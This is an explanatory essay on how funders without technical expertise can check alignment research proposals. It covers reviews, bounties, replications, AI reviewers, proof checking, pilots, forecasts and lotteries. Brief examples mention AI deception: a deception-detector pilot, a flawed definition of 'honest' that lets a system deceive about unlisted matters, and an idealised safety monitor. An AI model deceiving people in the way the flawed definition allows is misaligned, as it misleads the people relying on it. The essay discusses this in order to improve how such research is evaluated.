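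The case for checking a team's record is that a record is harder to fake than a plan. An LLM can write a convincing account of an experiment the team hopes to run, but it can't give the team five years of finished experiments that other people have used. A funder that checks records also has less reason to care who wrote the proposal.

The obvious objection to judging researchers by their track records is that it favours people who have already had money and opportunities. A researcher with three past grants will usually have more publications and collaborators than an equally good one with none. According to RoRI, Rees and Wilsdon warn that such systems could concentrate money on those who have already succeeded, and harm early-career researchers and people at less prestigious institutions. Rees has said that funders should take career stage into account when judging a track record, which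 would help early-career researchers more than experienced researchers who are new to the field.

Judging applicants by their publication records would harm alignment more than most fields, because alignment is young and many of its researchers came from other fields. A funder who looked only at alignment publications would miss a mathematician who has just become interested in alignment. The funder would also tend to favor applicants who share the views of whichever camp got funding first. If that camp is wrong about what matters, the funder will keep finding applicants with excellent records in the wrong kind of research.

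The profile that Rees and Wilsdon describe is also a weak guide to whether research is sound. Publication impact mostly means citations, and more-cited papers don't reliably hold up better. The number of someone's collaborators is an even weaker indicator of whether their results are right.

A funder can keep most of the advantage by looking at a piece of work instead of a career. Almost anyone ready to run a research project can produce one finished example, such as a replication of a published experiment, a piece of software or a careful criticism of someone else's method. An adviser can judge it without seeing the applicant's name or employer. The ACX and SFF evaluator likes giving outsiders their first grant, and finds it much easier to trust them when they can show results.

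Someone with a good idea may be the wrong person to carry it out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, invites proposals from people who don't expect to run the project, and helps find leaders for the ones it selects. This lets it judge the plan on its merits and then look for a team with the right record. A small funder may not have the contacts to do that, but it can still score the plan and the team separately. It might find that a weak team with a strong plan needs a partner, or that a strong team needs only a few months and a small first grant to come up with a better plan.

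## How can a funder pay to have the technical work checked?

A funder can pay people to look for mistakes, rerun an applicant's code, repeat an experiment or bet on whether a result will hold up. AI systems and proof-checking programs can do some of this work very cheaply. All of these checks miss some problems, but even a mediocre check can be worth its cost when grants are large.

### What a mediocre check is worth

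Suppose a funder has £1 million, gives grants of £100,000 and receives 30 applications, of which 9 are sound. It would fund 3 sound projects on average if it picked ten applications at random, or about 3.6 if it picked at random among the clearly written ones, using the pre-LLM figures from the earlier example.

Suppose the funder pays £2,000 for a technical review of each application, and reviewers pass 80 per cent of the sound ones and 40 per cent of the unsound ones. The reviews cost £60,000, which leaves enough for 9.4 grants (the funder can carry over the £40,000 left after nine grants to the next round). On average, 7.2 sound and 8.4 unsound applications pass, so 46 per cent of those that pass are sound. If the funder picks among them at random, it will back about 4.3 sound projects.

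| How the funder chooses | Cost of reviews | Grants | Sound projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | £0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| By clear prose | £0 | 10 | 3.6 |
| One review of each application | £60,000 | 9.4 | 4.3 |
| A second, independent review of those that pass | £91,200 | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| A second reviewer who copies the first | £91,200 | 9.1 | 4.2 |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends most on the reviewers' accuracy. If they passed 55 per cent of the unsound applications instead of 40, the funder would back 3.6 sound projects, the same number as if it had judged the prose for free. But LLMs have probably pushed the number it would get from judging prose down towards 3.0, so even fairly poor reviewers may now be worth hiring.

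The price of a review matters less, at least for large grants. Each review could cost up to about £7,000 before the funder would do better to choose by the clarity of the writing. But a funder with £200,000 to give in £20,000 grants could afford only seven after paying for the reviews, and would back about 3.2 sound projects.

The example also treats all sound projects as equally valuable, which alignment experts would dispute.

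### Paid reviewers and bounties

Peer reviewers are usually unpaid, and they missed many of the errors in the planted-error experiments. One remedy is to pay people for the errors they find, as software companies do with "bug bounties" for security flaws. The psychologist Malte Elson and two colleagues are trying this in a project called ERROR, which pays specialists to check highly cited papers in the social and behavioural sciences. According to Slashdot's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers*, which reposted part of Elson's account, a reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs (about $1,100) per paper, plus a bonus for any errors. Science Surf's *A bug bounty program in science* puts the largest bonus at 2,500 francs, for errors serious enough to require a retraction or a major correction.

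ERROR's biggest difficulty so far has been getting permission. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that the team selected 134 papers and only 17 authors agreed to a review. Some data no longer existed, and legal restrictions kept outsiders from seeing other data. A funder has more leverage because it can require applicants to provide access to their data and code. A proposal has no results to check yet, so the funder could ask reviewers to examine both the plan and the applicant's most relevant finished paper.

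Bounties also give reviewers a reason to exaggerate. A non-expert given a list of twelve "serious errors" can't tell which ones matter. ERROR's base fee helps, since reviewers are paid even if they report that a paper is fine. The funder could also ask the reviewer to explain how each error would change the paper's conclusion, let the applicant reply, and pay another specialist to rule only on the points still in dispute.

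Good checkers are also scarce. Ian Hussey, who runs ERROR with Elson, says checkers may need more technical knowledge than the authors, because they have to know which kinds of error are likely.

### Rerunning and repeating

A funder can pay someone to test a published result in three increasingly demanding ways: run the same analysis on the same data, try other reasonable analyses of those data, or collect new data. SCORE, the large American programme that tested human and automated forecasts of replication, did all three on social and behavioural research.

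The Center for Open Science reports that data were available for only 24 per cent of 600 papers. When checkers reran analyses using shared data and code, 91 per cent of results came out at least approximately the same, compared with only 38 per cent when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Rebuilding errors probably explain some of the difference, and careful researchers may be more willing to share. Requiring data and code still makes checking far easier, and a non-expert can confirm that the files exist.

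For the second test, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers in whatever way they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74 per cent of the time and the opposite conclusion 2 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, they found no effect or couldn't tell.

The third test, replication, costs the most. SCORE's replications used the original materials where possible, and according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), the typical one had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Even so, only about half of the findings replicated.

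The programme's different measures of credibility were only weakly related. A funder who pays for a successful rerun therefore learns that the arithmetic is right, but little about whether the finding would hold in new data. For a deception detector in an AI system, a rerun would confirm that the code produces the reported 80 per cent. A second analyst might score the ambiguous answers differently. Only a test on a new system, with new deceptive answers, would show whether the detector works outside the conditions its makers developed it in.

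Students can do some of the checking cheaply. At the University of Hong Kong, undergraduates and master's students have completed more than 120 replications of psychology and decision research as coursework or for theses, and more experienced researchers have checked many of them. A funder could pay newcomers to alignment to replicate well-known experiments. This would also give each newcomer the finished work that an outsider needs when applying for a first grant.

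### AI reviewers

AI systems have become good at spotting specific mistakes in finished papers. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used LLMs to insert errors that undermined the main claims of machine learning papers. The best model then available listed the faulty passage among its ten most likely errors 39 per cent of the time. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine learning preprints, and the best systems caught 71 per cent in astrophysics and 81 per cent in machine learning. Some of these errors were blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100, so the difference between the two studies doesn't measure a year's progress. Still, the results make AI review look worth paying for, especially in machine learning, where much alignment research appears.

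AI systems vary widely in how many errors they catch. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence prompt, the best caught about 60 per cent of the astrophysics errors and the worst caught 12 per cent. Two small models that other researchers had built for reviewing caught under 3 per cent. Price is a poor guide to performance. In Litvak's test, a general-purpose model costing about 30 cents a paper caught 71 of 100 planted errors, while a commercial reviewing tool costing about $50 a paper caught 57, including some that the other systems missed.

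False alarms are harder for a non-expert to deal with. Litvak's best model made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked how many of the extra comments were right. Zubeldia and colleagues tested systems on unaltered papers and found that most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10 per cent, although they had built one of the systems themselves. Older models could be much worse. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three open models flagged "clear errors" in most of the published articles they were given, and one of them, Gemma 3 27B, did so in almost all.

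An AI review also covers less than a good human one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI reviews with points from human reviewers that experts had judged correct, significant and well supported. One model's comments met that standard 94 per cent of the time, but it raised only 27 per cent of the valid human points. Another raised 38 per cent, but about a quarter of its comments did not meet the standard. At a large AI conference, people who answered an optional survey preferred AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The survey measured perceived quality, so a funder should give more weight to the tests with planted errors.

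Judging a proposal is harder, because it contains fewer facts to check. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several LLMs score 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' average scores, a little over half the correlation between two reviewers. That was with titles and summaries alone, and the correlation fell to 0.24 when the model was given the full text. With so few applications the drop could be chance, but a model that does as well without the methods section is probably not checking the methods.

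Thelwall and colleagues got a similar correlation, 0.26, for 2,267 recent British proposals. If the human scores are right, someone using the model to pick the better of two proposals would succeed 57 to 61 per cent of the time. To keep the applications confidential, both teams used medium-sized models that could run on private computers. The strongest current models might do better.

An AI reviewer can also be swayed by prose, the problem the funder was trying to avoid. Kousha and Thelwall compared ChatGPT's ratings of medical papers with Thelwall's own. In clinical medicine, the correlation between a paper's rating and how hard its abstract was to read was 0.33 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Thelwall. They didn't test whether the difficult prose caused the higher ratings. A funder could test that on its own AI reviewer by comparing the scores it gives to a plain version and an elaborate version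 of the same proposal.

At least one funder, a large Spanish charity called the "la Caixa" Foundation, already uses AI to screen proposals. It trained three language models on its past health proposals and their review scores. The system, described in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024), flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two experienced reviewers then look at it, and either can keep it in the competition. In the first real round, the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the reviewers removed 63 and kept 35. Only one of those 35 reached the interview stage, and it didn't win a grant.

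The foundation had first run the system in secret alongside its normal process. One proposal that the models flagged and both reviewers agreed to drop went on to win funding. That is a fairly good record, since 116 proposals picked at random would have included about six winners at the scheme's usual success rate of around 5 per cent. But that proposal was unlike those that normally succeed, and a model trained on past decisions will tend to flag unusual work for rejection, which could be harmful in alignment research.

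For now, a funder would do better to treat an AI review as a list of questions than as a score. With the applicant's permission, the funder could run two or three models for a few pounds and give their comments to the applicant and a human reviewer.

### Machine-checked proofs

Some alignment research consists of mathematics, and a machine-checked proof can give a funder near certainty about one part of it. Researchers write the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by the permitted rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, however badly the accompanying paper is written. The funder can pay a programmer to run the check, and neither of them needs to understand the argument.

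The programmer should also list everything the proof assumes. Lean lets authors leave a placeholder for a missing step, and a non-expert might not notice the warning Lean gives.

A proof-checking program can't check whether a theorem is relevant to alignment. For example, someone could prove that if a monitor detects every dangerous action before an AI system takes it, and the system always stops when the monitor flags an action, then the system never takes a dangerous action. The program would accept the proof immediately, but the theorem is useless because it assumes such a monitor exists, and building one is the hard problem.

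A paper might define an AI system as "honest" if its answers match a list of approved answers, and then prove that a training method produces honest systems. The proof could be correct even though the definition allows a system to deceive people about anything not on the list. A funder should therefore pay an expert to translate the definitions and assumptions into ordinary language and say which of them hold for real AI systems. This is a much smaller job than checking a long proof, and a non-expert can follow much of the answer.

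### Small first grants and payment afterwards

A funder can pay a team to do a small part of the work instead of predicting whether the team can do it. The first grant works best if it ends in a result that a third party can verify. For example, a funder might give a team £10,000 to run its deception detector on 100 answers prepared by another group. The team isn't told which answers are deceptive, and the other group counts the hits and false alarms.

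In the worked example, about 16 applications pass the first review. Giving each £10,000 for a pilot would cost £156,000, but each winner would need only £90,000 more. The funder could still make 8.7 full grants, so the pilots would be worth their cost if they raised the share of sound projects from 46 per cent to about 50 per cent.

Applicants may choose pilots that are too easy, so the other group should set the test. Some research doesn't divide into pilots. A theorist may have nothing to show after three months, and few people will leave a secure job for a grant that short.

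The statistician Adrian Barnett would go further and move most reviewing to the end of a project, so that reviewers assess finished work instead of promises. In Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape*, he describes using an AI tool to produce a nearly finished grant application in two hours with little intellectual input. Under his proposal, a group that completed a good experiment on time would receive more money for its next one. Reviewers would score whether the group did the research competently, not whether the treatment worked, so nobody would lose money for reporting a disappointing result.

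Non-experts would still need to hire competent reviewers, and researchers need money before they have results. Barnett accepts that the system would work badly for early-career researchers and risky projects. Small first grants would help early-career researchers, who could earn a larger grant within months.

### Prediction markets and forecasts

Prediction markets let people bet on whether something will happen. If a contract pays £1 when a finding replicates and people will pay 70p for it, the price implies about a 70 per cent chance of replication. The economist Anna Dreber and colleagues published an early test of these markets on psychology findings in 2015. Across that test and several later ones, prices correlated at 0.58 with whether the findings replicated.

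Prediction markets did less well in a newer test. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) gave researchers $50 each to bet on the Hong Kong replications. The correlation between the market's predictions and the results was 0.43, but with only 28 studies the true figure could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.69. Traders were too optimistic, as in the earlier markets, expecting 70 per cent of the findings to replicate when 57 per cent did.

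The market stakes came to only about $200 a study, but a simple survey may be nearly as good. In the earlier projects, the average of the forecasters' private estimates correlated with the outcomes at 0.56, though the survey did worse than the market in the new test. A funder with ten willing experts could ask each for a probability and average the answers.

Forecasters need a question that somebody will eventually answer, such as "Will the detector catch at least 60 of 100 planted deceptions?" rather than "Will this research make advanced AI safer?" A funder could collect forecasts on 20 such questions and promise to run the tests for five of them, chosen at random afterwards. The forecasters would have a reason to take all 20 seriously, and the funder would learn which forecasters to listen to next time. Chandrashekar and colleagues consider replications much more informative than forecasts,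 so the forecasts are most useful for deciding what to test.

### Lotteries above a threshold

A lottery can keep a funder from basing awards on distinctions that reviewers can't make, though it doesn't check the technical work. The Swiss National Science Foundation has used one since 2022. The Chinese science outlet 返朴 (2026) explains in *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* that a statistical model gives each proposal a range of plausible ranks instead of a single one. If a proposal's range crosses the funding line, the panel can put it in a draw with the others in the same position.

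The British Academy uses a simpler system for small research grants. Reviewers decide which applications meet a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners at random from those that do. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), applications rose by about 70 per cent, and around 60 per cent have passed the threshold in each round. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17 per cent of the awards, up from 11 per cent. The Volkswagen Foundation reports that women submitted one in four of the proposals it approved under a partly random system, compared with one in six before. These funders may well have become fairer, but these figures don't show whether the winners did better research. The British Academy extended its trial to 2028 partly because it needs more time to find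 out.

A German funder of university teaching held a lottery before peer review. Applicants sent outlines of up to 1,500 characters, and the funder drew 500 outlines, whose applicants then submitted full proposals for review (Times Higher Education, *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*). *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) estimates that this cut the economic cost by 68 per cent compared with a conventional process. The lottery spares most applicants from writing a long proposal, but it also rejects sound ideas before anyone has read them.

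Critics object that a lottery ignores how well a project builds on existing methods and questions, which experts can judge. This objection is stronger against a lottery among all proposals than against one limited to proposals that experts have already approved. Bulla and Mikula recommend lotteries partly because so many AI-assisted proposals now get excellent scores. But if 95 per cent of proposals clear the threshold, a draw among them is little better than a draw among all the applicants. The threshold should therefore depend on something other than the proposal's text, such as a successful pilot.

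Lotteries also let a funder compare winners and losers who were equally good to begin with, because chance decides who gets the money. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, did this with 88 researchers from a New Zealand scheme. An alignment funder could do the same, which would test its grants more fairly than comparing winners with near misses.

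### Who checks the checkers?

A funder who can't judge alignment research may be no better at judging alignment reviewers. Hiring someone to choose the reviewers means the funder has to judge that person instead, and hiring more reviewers doesn't help much if they all make the same mistakes. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families was worth only about two independent votes. In the worked example, the second review raised the number of sound projects from 4.3 to 5.7 only because the second reviewer's mistakes were independent of the first's.

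Still, choosing checkers is easier than choosing projects, because a funder can test checkers on questions with known answers. It could ask a researcher to take a good paper they wrote, put ten serious errors into a copy, and list them. Some should be omissions, such as a missing control group, since AI systems are bad at noticing those. The funder then sends the altered paper to several candidate reviewers and compares their reports with the researcher's list, which takes careful reading but no expertise. The researcher might plant errors that are too easy to find, so the candidates' scores relative to each other matter more than the totals.

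One such paper can separate good reviewers from weak ones reasonably well. A reviewer who typically finds 60 per cent of errors has about an 83 per cent chance of finding at least five out of ten, while one who typically finds 30 per cent has about a 15 per cent chance. A second paper would make the test more reliable, and the same two papers could be used to test AI reviewers for almost nothing. The funder should also include an unaltered paper, to identify reviewers who report fatal flaws in every paper.

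A funder can also keep a record of how often each reviewer's predictions come true. If a reviewer predicts that a pilot will fail because the detector only recognises long answers, the funder can soon check that against the pilot's results. After 20 or 30 such predictions, the funder will know more about the reviewer than it could have learned from any reference.

This works only for questions researchers can test on today's systems. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting whether a detector will still help when AI systems are far more capable.
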